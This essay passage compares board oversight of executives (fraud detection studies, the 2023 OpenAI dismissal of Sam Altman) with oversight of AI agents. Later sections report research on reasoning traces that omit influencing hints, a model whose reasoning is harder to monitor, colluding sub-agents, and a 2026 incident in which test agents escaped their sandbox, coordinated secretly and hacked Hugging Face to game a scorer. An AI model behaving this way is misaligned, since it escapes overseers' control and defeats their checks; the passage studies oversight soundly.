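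The pump company's supervisory board might apply the ruling like this. Suppose again that the company has lost 150 million euros on the foundry. The CEO has assets of 5 million, and her liability insurance covers up to 50 million. The lawyers estimate a 60 per cent chance of winning and expect to charge 3 million. The expected return is 0.6 × 55 − 3 = 30 million euros, so the board should normally sue, although even if it won the full 55 million, the company would still be 95 million short.

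Most of the money would therefore come from insurance, which also protects the CEO. German law makes her bear at least a tenth of the loss herself, up to a cap of at least one and a half times her fixed annual salary, but she can buy separate cover for that share. Policies normally exclude deliberate breaches of duty. If the company proved that she had invented the rival bidder, the insurer could refuse to pay, and the company could then recover only her 5 million. The company therefore has a financial reason to accuse her of carelessness instead.

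American cases have a similar problem. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large companies, none of which ended in a verdict. They explain that insurance stops protecting managers once a court finds fraud, so both sides prefer to settle. Settlements almost never include an admission of wrongdoing, and the public never learns for certain whether the executives meant to deceive anyone.

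### What happens to the people whom regulators name

Executives whom the authorities hold responsible for misconduct usually suffer for it. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Department of Justice identified as responsible for false accounts in 788 cases between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93 per cent had lost their jobs, and most of them had been explicitly dismissed. Dismissal was more likely if the misconduct had cost shareholders more and if the company was better governed. Of all those identified, 28 per cent faced criminal charges, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years. Many also paid fines, lost money on their shares or faced limits on their future employment.

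Some of these people would have left anyway. If a tenth of executives leave in an ordinary year, about 41 per cent of any group will have gone after five years, which is still far below 93 per cent. The figures also describe only people whom the authorities chose to pursue, which is a more serious limitation.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has a wider range of cases because it surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), senior people get off more lightly than their staff:

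| | Owners and executives | Ordinary employees |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) loss | $475,000 | $50,000 |
| Typical time before discovery | 23 months | 8 months |
| Employer dismissed them | 52% | 75% |
| No punishment by the employer | 12% | 2% |

Part of the difference is that nobody can dismiss a company's owner. Employers also avoid publicity. They referred 54 per cent of cases to law enforcement, down from 69 per cent in the 2008 survey. About 72 per cent of referrals led to a conviction, so roughly two in five of all cases ended in a conviction. Of the organisations that didn't refer a case, 51 per cent said internal discipline was enough and 35 per cent feared bad publicity. A quarter of employers sued, and those that did usually won or settled, but more than half of all employers recovered nothing.

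Lost reputation can be the largest cost of false accounts, but much of it falls on people other than the executives responsible. In *The cost to firms of cooking the books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 companies that the SEC had pursued. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. Damage to reputation cost the companies over 7.5 times as much, because customers bought less and lenders and suppliers asked for better terms. Shareholders bear that loss, including those the executives deceived. An executive bears part of it only through the shares she owns and the jobs she can no longer get.

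### Who brings misconduct to light

These consequences follow only if somebody discovers the misconduct. To find out who usually does, Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined lawsuits that shareholders had filed against American companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept companies with assets above $750 million and dropped cases that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. For each remaining case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had set off the events that exposed the misconduct. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

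In about 30 per cent of the cases the company itself revealed the fraud, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. The remaining 152 cases divide as follows:

| Who exposed the alleged fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Outside auditors | 10.5% |
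| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job was to catch fraud, found about one case in six. Employees and industry regulators did better because they came across evidence in their ordinary work. Journalists tended to expose bigger scandals, as they later did at Wirecard. Their share rose to 24 per cent when Dyck and colleagues weighted each case by the fines and settlements it led to.

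Employees who speak up take a considerable risk. They stayed anonymous in 45 per cent of the cases they exposed. In 82 per cent of the cases where their names became public, they claimed to have been dismissed, forced to resign or given very different work. Auditors also had reasons to stay quiet. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the account within about a year, compared with about 15 per cent of those whose client's fraud came out another way.

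Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. An American who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. These rewards matter most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds there, against 14 per cent in other industries. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the job protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had encouraged more employees to come forward. In 2010, after the period they studied, Congress created similar rewards for people who report securities fraud to the SEC.

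The study leaves out small companies, frauds that nobody discovered, and frauds that a board stopped before the public heard of them. Boards and internal auditors may therefore be more useful than these figures suggest. Employees may be too, because a journalist or short seller may have had a secret source inside the company. The short sellers' share is partly a guess because they rarely identify themselves. The researchers credited them whenever bets against a company's shares had risen unusually far before the news broke.

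The ACFE's survey covers smaller organisations and more countries. Its 2,402 cases come from investigations between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, internal audit 15 per cent, management review 13 per cent, and outside audit only about 2 per cent. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, and customers and suppliers about a third. Organisations with a formal channel for tips typically discovered a fraud after 11 months, and those without one after 17 months, but organisations that set up such channels may also be more careful in other ways.

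Most of these frauds are thefts from an employer. False accounts featured in only 6 per cent of cases, so the survey offers little evidence about CEOs who deceive investors to make their companies look better. Each member described only the largest fraud he or she had investigated, and the survey excluded cases where the investigator wasn't reasonably sure who had done it. About 22 per cent of respondents were internal auditors and 2 per cent were outside auditors, which may have affected both groups' shares.

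Neither study measures how much fraud the fear of an audit prevents.

### How much nobody finds

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undiscovered, using the fall of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large American companies when the Enron scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for problems that Andersen had missed. Journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors also became suspicious. Companies with other auditors faced less of this extra scrutiny.

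The estimate works as follows:

1. Take frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so that the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.
2. Count how many came to light between then and the end of 2003, separately for Andersen's former clients and for other companies.
3. Assume that fraud had been equally common in both groups.
4. Assume that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients.
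5. Divide the rate of discovery at the other companies by the rate at Andersen's former clients. The result is the share of frauds that come to light in normal times.

The published totals imply that auditors helped to reveal frauds at 7 of 353 former Andersen clients (2 per cent) and 14 of 2,404 other companies (0.58 per cent). The ratio of the second rate to the first is about 0.29. For corrections of accounts, excluding clerical errors, the ratio is 0.34. The researchers combined the two measures and estimated that a third of frauds come to light, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent.

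In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were allegedly committing a securities fraud that later came to light. If those cases are a third of the total, about 10 per cent of large companies were committing one, with an interval from 7 to 14 per cent. Securities fraud here includes publishing false accounts and failing to tell investors about another offence, such as price fixing.

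The assumption in step 4 is almost certainly false, since even suspicious auditors miss some frauds. This error means the estimate understates how much fraud goes undetected. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80 per cent of the frauds at Andersen's clients, only about 27 per cent of frauds come to light in normal times.

Step 3 matters more, because an error there could make undetected fraud look more common than it is. If Andersen's clients had been twice as likely as other companies to commit fraud, the discovery rate would be two-thirds, not one-third. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures from before the scandal, including statistical scores that predict manipulation, and Andersen's clients looked no worse on any of them. The former clients also didn't have significantly more fraud discovered between 2004 and 2006, after the panic had passed. This is fairly good evidence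 that Andersen's clients weren't more prone to fraud, but it can't quite exclude the possibility that Andersen had hidden its clients' frauds so well that neither the scores nor the authorities detected them.

The small numbers are another weakness. If new auditors had found five of those frauds at Andersen's clients instead of seven, the first estimate would have been 0.41. The combined figure relies heavily on 168 corrected accounts, many of which may have corrected honest mistakes. Based on securities fraud alone, the discovery rate is 47 per cent, which would mean that about 7 per cent of companies were committing fraud. The estimates have also changed since an earlier draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), which put the share of fraud that comes to light at a quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven.

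The data also come mostly from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act could have had much effect, and Dyck and colleagues don't claim to know whether the act helped. Read cautiously, the data suggest that at least half of the frauds at large American companies went undiscovered around 2000. If the chance of discovery is one in three, then by the formula for deterring false reports, the penalty would have to be at least twice the gain, even if the company also took the gain back.

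### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

A board can also discover what it considers misconduct and dismiss the CEO, but the dismissal may not last. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was unusual in 2023 because the board of a non-profit controlled the business. No shareholders could vote the directors out, so on paper few boards were freer to act.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. The directors had not prepared the staff or Microsoft, the largest investor, for the news.

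Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft offered him and Altman jobs and said it would take their colleagues too. By Monday evening more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned and the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were due to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would come back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

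The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the review found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the directors had acted within their powers. But it also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. It found that concerns about product safety, the company's finances or its statements to investors had not caused the dismissal. Altman rejoined the board that month. The board that commissioned the review had taken office as part of the deal that brought him back. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't judge how well the evidence supports its conclusions.

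Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a May 2024 podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that two executives had described their experiences with him to the directors and supplied screenshots.

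In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of its evidence had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. He had sent the memo in a form that would disappear because he feared that Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard of them. He also said that the board had been inexperienced and had rushed the process, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the removal.

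The directors had followed common advice for boards by listening to executives below the CEO and acting on what they heard. But much of their evidence was second-hand, and they gave the staff no reasons for dismissing Altman that might have outweighed his popularity. They clearly had the legal power to dismiss him, but they had no way to keep the company running without him, and Microsoft's offer meant that he could take most of it with him.

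A slower inquiry might have helped. The directors could have put the accusations to Altman, asked someone independent to check the memo, and had an explanation ready for the employees on Monday morning. But the delay would have given Altman several weeks to win over the staff and investors before the vote.

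## The argument that AI can be overseen as executives are

Boards miss lies and auditors miss frauds, yet companies still trust chief executives with 400-million-euro purchases. This suggests an argument for trusting AI systems too:

1. A board can't see a chief executive's reasoning directly, and never could.
2. Proxy mechanisms, such as reports, audits and dismissal, made it acceptable to delegate to her all the same.
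3. People who rely on an AI system can't see its reasoning directly either.
4. Therefore similar mechanisms can make it acceptable to delegate to AI systems.

The conclusion can be read as a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that being unable to fully observe a decision-maker is not, by itself, a reason to refuse to delegate to it. One example of reasonable delegation to such a decision-maker is enough to establish this, and chief executives are an example. The strong claim is that the mechanisms boards already use would be enough to oversee AI systems. Whether this is true depends on why those mechanisms work on executives. If an audit keeps a CEO honest because she fears losing her job, it may not have the same effect on an AI system without that fear.

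The second premise is also weaker than it seems. If only about a third of frauds at large companies are discovered, the mechanisms can't be the whole reason people accept delegation to executives. People also accept it because somebody has to run the company, and until recently every candidate was a person. An AI system usually competes with a person who could do the same work, so a company can ask which would be easier to oversee.

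Suppose the pump company has an AI system buy materials for the foundry and quote prices to customers who want spare parts. In March the system switches to the cheaper moulding sand that later spoils one high-pressure housing in five, and the directors have to decide whether it should keep buying materials.

### The case for the comparison

The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people actually want. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) compares it with the problem of governing companies. In a passage quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), Tallarita points out that investors can write some rules for a company but, like AI programmers, can't write one for every situation.

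Weitzel, in *AI Governance as Corporate Governance*, argues that corporate lawyers have worked on alignment for a century under other names. They use "agency costs" for an agent's failure to serve its principal and "corporate purpose" for its effect on everyone else. He therefore expects AI developers to find solutions in corporate theory. He tested one, a governance structure with several tiers, and reports that it improved control and performance compared with a single AI agent. This test is better evidence than the resemblance between the two fields alone. But it covers only one structure, and Weitzel accepts that corporate solutions will need to be adapted for AI.

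Tallarita is a more cautious supporter. According to a review by Matteo Gatti in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he thinks the main safety valve in corporate governance is the right to decide whatever a contract left open. A board has such a right, since it can overrule or remove a CEO who does something nobody foresaw. But the right is useless if the owner of a machine can't switch it off. For catastrophic risks, Tallarita wants governments to impose controls like those on nuclear proliferation, and he expects corporate governance to help only during a transition.

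He also worries about the boards of companies that build AI. Microsoft's offer to hire Sam Altman and his colleagues was nearly equivalent to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders, so even a board with full control of its company may be unable to stop people from continuing the work elsewhere. Neither worry is a strong objection to letting a system buy sand, as long as the pump company can quickly stop it.

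The fullest defence of the weak reading concerns a slightly different case, in which directors use an AI system's prediction but make the decision themselves. Some German scholars think a board gives up its authority if it relies on a prediction nobody can explain. Langenbucher (2025), in *Ownership and Trust*, disagrees, arguing that a board gives up its authority only if it commits in advance to following the system's recommendation. Such a commitment would be just as wrong if the system were easy to explain or the adviser were human.

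Otherwise, she argues, the prediction is a "known unknown", like the future price of iron. Her example is a drug company deciding whether to invest in research based on protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. The directors need to know how reliable the predictions are, what it would cost to test them and how much the company would lose if they were wrong. They can decide sensibly without knowing how the system made the predictions, as they could if a human researcher had made them.

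Langenbucher does not extend this to every decision. Suppose a bank uses an opaque system to decide who gets loans. The law forbids the bank to discriminate by sex, so programmers tell the system to ignore a customer's sex, but the system may infer it from her first name. The directors can't treat this as one more business risk and weigh the extra profit against the likely cost of lawsuits, because they have no discretion to break the law. Some courts might be satisfied if the bank had blocked the forbidden data, while others might not allow an opaque system at all.

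The weak reading therefore holds, except for decisions that a company must be able to show were lawful. The pump company could fairly easily defend using an opaque system to forecast iron prices, but would find it much harder to defend using one to choose which job applicants to reject, even if its choices were good.

### One standard or two

Anyone who demands a full account of how an AI system works is asking for something no CEO has ever given. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019) suspect that algorithms are held to a higher standard of transparency than people. People are often wrong about what influenced them, like the shoppers who were swayed by the position of the stockings but never mentioned it. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should have to give the kind of justification that people give each other, which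 refers to aims and beliefs and leaves out the underlying mechanisms.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, reply that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. A company has practical reasons to ask for more. When a purchasing manager says he dropped a supplier for being late, his colleagues can guess what he will do about the next late supplier, because they have known people all their lives. They have much less experience of how an AI system's stated reasons relate to what it does next. A fault in an AI system can also affect every company that uses it, whereas purchasing managers at different companies tend to make different mistakes.

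The evidence about people doesn't show that the human standard is high enough. Directors accept a CEO's word about her motives partly because they can't observe those motives directly. If a company could examine an AI system more thoroughly at a reasonable price, it would be odd to decline because it can't examine the CEO the same way. But a company that rejected every system it couldn't fully explain might end up using a person who was harder to check and worse at the job.

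### Questions that nobody can answer

Executives can fulfil a duty to explain only if someone knows the answer. Strohn was writing about systems that change their own algorithm as they keep learning in use, so even the programmer can't predict how they will develop. An executive can tell the supervisory board little more than where the company uses such a system and what its experience with it has been. Asking her harder questions won't help, because nobody has the missing information.

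Strohn does not conclude that such systems are unlawful, and he thinks an executive isn't at fault merely because she can't see inside one. She may be at fault if she noticed too late that it was going wrong, covered up the problem, lacked effective monitoring, or should never have installed it. The supervisory board can therefore still question her about letting the system buy sand, even if nobody can explain why it chose this sand.

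Strohn thinks the safest course is to do without self-learning AI. He accepts that a company making self-driving cars or medical robots may have to use it if its competitors do. He says such a company should tell shareholders, prospective investors and business partners where it uses AI that it can't fully control, and let them decide whether to accept the risk. Disclosure is a sensible remedy for people who can sell their shares or buy their pumps elsewhere, but it does little for someone who works next to a faulty pump at a chemical works.

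Many of today's language models don't keep learning in the way Strohn described. Their developers leave them unchanged between updates, and the models readily answer questions about their choices. The supervisory board then has to find out whether those answers are true, as it does with the CEO's answers.

A board can also ask good questions about what an AI system was approved to do and miss that it now does something else. Erpenbach warns in *Board Oversight of AI* that a system can keep its approval, documents and place on the risk register after what it does has changed. A company may approve a tool for summarising documents and later use it to rank them, or the provider may change the system's behaviour in a routine update that nobody at the company reviews.

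Suppose the pump company's directors approved the system only for recommending suppliers. The buyers carefully check its first hundred recommendations and find nothing wrong. By autumn they click "approve" without reading, so in practice the system chooses the suppliers, though an auditor would still find a human signature on every order.

Human organisations have the same problem. The Israeli CEO chose a strategic partner, and his board approved only the legal papers. But he knew he had made the choice, and a director could have asked him about it. At the pump company, nobody decided that the system should choose the suppliers. Erpenbach wants boards to keep their approvals and audit trails, and to recheck whether the system still does the job they approved after every major update or new use.

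### What the mechanisms assume about a person

Kolt divides the usual remedies for agency problems into incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Lawyers and economists designed all of them for people, and he doubts that they will work as well on AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. The mechanisms that boards use rest on at least five assumptions about an executive:

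| Assumption | Where a board depends on it | Does an AI system fit it? |
|---|---|---|
| She fears losing something | Dismissal, recovery of pay, deterrence by audit | Not by default, and making it fit could be dangerous |
| She remains the same person | Explanations after the event, reputation | Only while someone keeps the version fixed |
| She works at human speed | Approval in advance, quarterly reports | No, unless the company slows it down |
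| She shares other people's unwritten rules | Short instructions, wide discretion | Partly |
| Her colleagues may talk | Tips, questions to staff | Less, if it has replaced the colleagues |

**Fear of loss.** An AI system doesn't by default value money, freedom or reputation, so Kolt thinks fines, prison and disgrace are unlikely to deter it. In the formula for deterring false reports, the penalty is therefore zero, and imperfect audits couldn't deter a system that gained from lying. But the system also has no bonus to protect, so it lacks one common motive executives have for lying.

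Kolt adds that an AI agent often causes harm because it is incompetent at an unfamiliar task rather than disloyal, and a bonus wouldn't fix incompetence. This is only partly reassuring, since he also notes that AI systems can already deceive people, and a more capable system may make fewer honest mistakes without becoming more truthful.

A developer could try to make a system care about its own money. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who objects that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. A system that valued its freedom might resist being switched off, which is the board's simplest remedy. It seems safer to use the threat of loss to deter the people who build and use the system. Kolt suggests dividing liability among them according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The rule needs care because if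 companies were liable only for systems they controlled closely, they would gain by controlling them less.

Courts would also have to rely less on intention. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point* (2025), a post by the finance professor Wei Jiang, gives the example of spoofing, placing orders and then cancelling them to mislead other traders. Spoofing is a crime in the United States if the trader means to deceive. In simulations, trading systems have learned to do it simply because it was profitable. Jiang describes an emerging approach that would hold the company or the developer responsible for the harm whatever anyone intended, much as the law already does with dangerous products.

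Audits would keep part of their value even if they deterred nothing. When internal auditors find a fault in the purchasing system, the company can fix the fault or stop using the system.

**A lasting identity.** A year after the foundry purchase, the directors could still question the executive who had made it. If the provider replaces the purchasing system's model in June, a director who asks in the autumn about the March order will be questioning a different model under the same name. The company could reduce this problem by recording which version made each decision and, if the provider allows it, keeping the old version available. Kolt cites proposals for identifying AI agents and logging their actions.

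A stored version of the system would let the board test a decision in a way it can't with a CEO. The board could give the system the March decision again with one fact changed, such as both kinds of sand having the same price, and see whether its choice changed. It can't rerun the CEO's decision to see whether she would still buy the foundry without the rumour. Kolt points out that researchers can run experiments on AI agents that would be impossible on people.

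The CEO worked at human speed, taking two months to turn a rumour into a proposal, which gave the directors time to read about it. The AI system might quote prices for 5,000 spare parts a day. Directors can still use sampling to find common faults, because a sample of 60 quotes is about as likely to catch one whether the system has issued 5,000 quotes or a million.

Rare faults are hard to catch by sampling. Over a quarter with 63 working days, the system would issue 315,000 quotes, so a fault in one of every 10,000 would produce about 30 bad ones. A sample of 60 would almost certainly miss them all. This would matter little if each bad quote cost the company a few euros, but one that offered a chemical plant the wrong valve could be disastrous. The company could limit what the system may sell without approval, but this would make it slower.

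It could also use a second AI system to check every quote. Kolt calls this promising but potentially perilous, because the monitor can fail in the same ways as the system it checks. People might also become less careful once they knew the monitor was there.

Boards don't tell CEOs not to poison a competitor's staff. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) argues that contracts between people can leave so much unsaid because law and culture fill the gaps. An AI system also needs some way to fill them. Jiang describes a case in which researchers asked an AI system to design a railway network with the lowest possible risk of collisions, and its solution was to stop all the trains.

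Kolt gives the example of an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which customers the agent may target or how it may advertise. Under American agency law, a human agent is supposed to work out what the person they act for reasonably wants and, in some circumstances, to ask. Developers could try to build systems that are uncertain about their users' goals and therefore ask more often, but every question takes up time that delegation was meant to save.

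AI systems have probably come closest to people on this assumption. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can often state the unwritten rule when asked. A company still has to test whether a model follows the rule when breaking it would bring better results.

Employees can expose an executive's misconduct because she needs other people to carry out her plans. The CEO's finance team knew about the two alternatives to buying the foundry, and any member of the team could have told a director. If an AI system had done the analysis alone, no employee would have known about the alternatives, although a log might have recorded them.

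An AI agent may have something like colleagues, since it can create other agents to help with a task. Kolt asks whether these should report only to the agent that created them or also to the person at the top, and notes that agents might collude. A company could require them to report to a person, but it would have to check that they did. It might do better to keep some human buyers who understand the work and know whom to call.

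### Whose word may directors take?

According to Strohn, the Hong Kong investment company Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm a full vote on its board. He thinks German law clearly would not allow this on either of a company's boards. Directors elsewhere are more likely to use AI for advice, and they need to know whether the law protects them if that advice is bad.

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, which lets directors rely on officers, employees, board committees and outside experts, does not clearly cover AI systems. Lawyers writing on Mondaq conclude that directors have to rely on the people who use and check the system, not on its output. The statute also covers the company's records, and directors might argue that an AI-generated report is one of them. Depending on that argument would be risky, because someone would still need to vouch for the report.

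Langenbucher would have courts consider how much of a decision the board took from an AI system and how much discretion the law gives directors over the subject. She sees no need to decide whether the system is more like a pocket calculator or an outside expert. Under her approach, courts would apply little scrutiny to a board that used AI only as the starting point for a new strategy, but a great deal if it let an opaque system settle a question of legal compliance.

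She notes that the existing rules assume human advisers, whom directors can question and whose incentives they can consider. In a 2011 German case, managers had relied on a law firm whose partner sat on their supervisory board, and his plan for raising capital turned out to be illegal. The court expected the managers to check whether the advice was plausible. Directors can partly check an AI system's advice in this way, for example by comparing its forecast for iron prices with what they know of the market. But they can't assume that its answers to their questions have the same value as a lawyer's, even if the answers sound similar.

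Suppose the pump company follows the Mondaq lawyers' advice and makes an employee responsible for checking the system's quotes before they go out. With 5,000 quotes in an eight-hour day, he would have less than six seconds for each. He would have to rely on the system, even though the directors could say that they had relied on a person.

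## How each mechanism works when the supervised party is an AI system

An employee who has six seconds to check each quote can't oversee the system that writes them, but a board can spend weeks on one large decision. Suppose an AI agent, rather than the CEO, runs the pump company's search for acquisitions. The agent receives the banker's rumour by email, drops the same two alternatives, and in May sends the directors the same recommendation to pay 400 million euros, citing "advanced interest from a competitor".

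The agent has no salary to increase. But its developer might have trained it partly on whether customers accepted its proposals, and it could then have learned to write papers that boards approve, even for bad purchases. The directors would want to know whether this, the rumour or the savings produced the recommendation. They have a counterpart for each mechanism they use with a CEO:

| With a chief executive | With an AI agent |
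|---|---|
| Reports and explanations | The agent's paper, its answers and its reasoning trace |
| Minutes | The action log |
| Internal and outside audit | Tests on a copy of the agent, and audits of its developer |
| Public disclosure | System cards and incident reports |
| Dismissal, lost pay, prosecution | Retraining, restriction, withdrawal |

### The agent's own account

A director can ask the agent as many questions as she likes and it will answer them all, but its answers may not match what determined the recommendation. Many current models also write out a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, while working towards an answer. A board has nothing like this for a CEO. If the trace contained a line such as "the board will approve faster if the paper mentions a rival", the directors would learn something that no CEO would tell them.

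Researchers test whether these reasoning traces are complete by planting hints. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports one such test by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a complete trace would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in 25 per cent of these cases, and those of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39 per cent. Claude's incomplete traces were longer on average than its complete ones, so it wasn't leaving the hint out to be brief.

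These figures are poor, but none of the shoppers who chose between identical stockings mentioned that position had influenced their choice. The comparison slightly favors the models, because the hint was part of the text they had to read.

Newer tests find much more in the trace than in the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced an open-weight model, one that anybody can download:

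| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would find the hint in a third of the cases, compared with 88 per cent for someone who also read the traces. The pump company's directors should therefore ask for the trace as well as the paper. Some developers show customers only a summary of the trace, so the company would have to agree on access to the full version before it bought the agent.

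The newer study got its 88 per cent by searching for keywords that refer to the hint. A model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it, so the figure doesn't prove that models have become more candid since Anthropic's test. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored traces in two ways, and found 69.7 per cent faithful by one method and 82.6 per cent by the other. The results differed most, by 43 percentage points, for hints that told the model what the user believed. In their traces, models of every family were also less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that invited them to break a rule. This is a problem for a board, because an agent that has picked up what the directors want to hear is under social pressure.

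Reasoning traces may also become less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI based these findings mostly on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

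OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the system that raised the flags relied on reasoning traces, some of the drop could be because Astra's traces reveal less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its trace.

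Astra has a "looped" design, which passes information through the same parts of the model several times before any text appears. According to Fortune (2026), several safety researchers were less worried about Astra itself than that competitors would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

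For now, a board with access to the trace has better evidence of an agent's reasons than of a CEO's, but the board depends on the developer to preserve that advantage.

### A log in place of minutes

An action log is the automatic record of what an AI system received, produced and did. In the foundry case it would contain the banker's email, the calculations for the two rejected alternatives and every draft of the May paper. The directors might find that the first draft called the rival's interest "unconfirmed" and the fourth called it "advanced". The CEO's lunch left no such record. Her minutes were only four sentences long, and she could comment on them before the directors approved them. But if the banker had phoned an employee instead, the log would contain only what the employee passed on to the agent.

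The European Union's AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically, and developers and business users will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Choosing which company to buy isn't on the high-risk list, so the act probably wouldn't require the pump company to keep a log. The six-month minimum would also be too short for directors who review a purchase after a year.

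An incident in July 2026 shows how much investigators can learn from a log. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, some of the agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders study the incident, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

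OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to make an automated scorer pass them anyway. They broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

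Wijk and colleagues could trace a message to the agent that sent it and then read that agent's reasoning at the time, which is better evidence than few investigators of human misconduct have had. To estimate how many messages their transcripts missed, they picked 100 at random and looked for the sender of each. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The transcripts also gave some evidence of motives, because agents had written that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but that they would join because it might help the others.

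Nobody put this evidence together in time to prevent the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a system that supplied them with software. The staff took the system offline, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't grasp the significance of the messages, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

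Blue Bell's laboratory results had similarly reached management but not the board. Even a perfect log doesn't help if the person who sees the warning lacks the authority or context to act on it.

The size of the record was another obstacle. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). A transcript of two million tokens contains roughly 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A director who spent all 300 of her annual hours of board work reading could finish three transcripts of that length.

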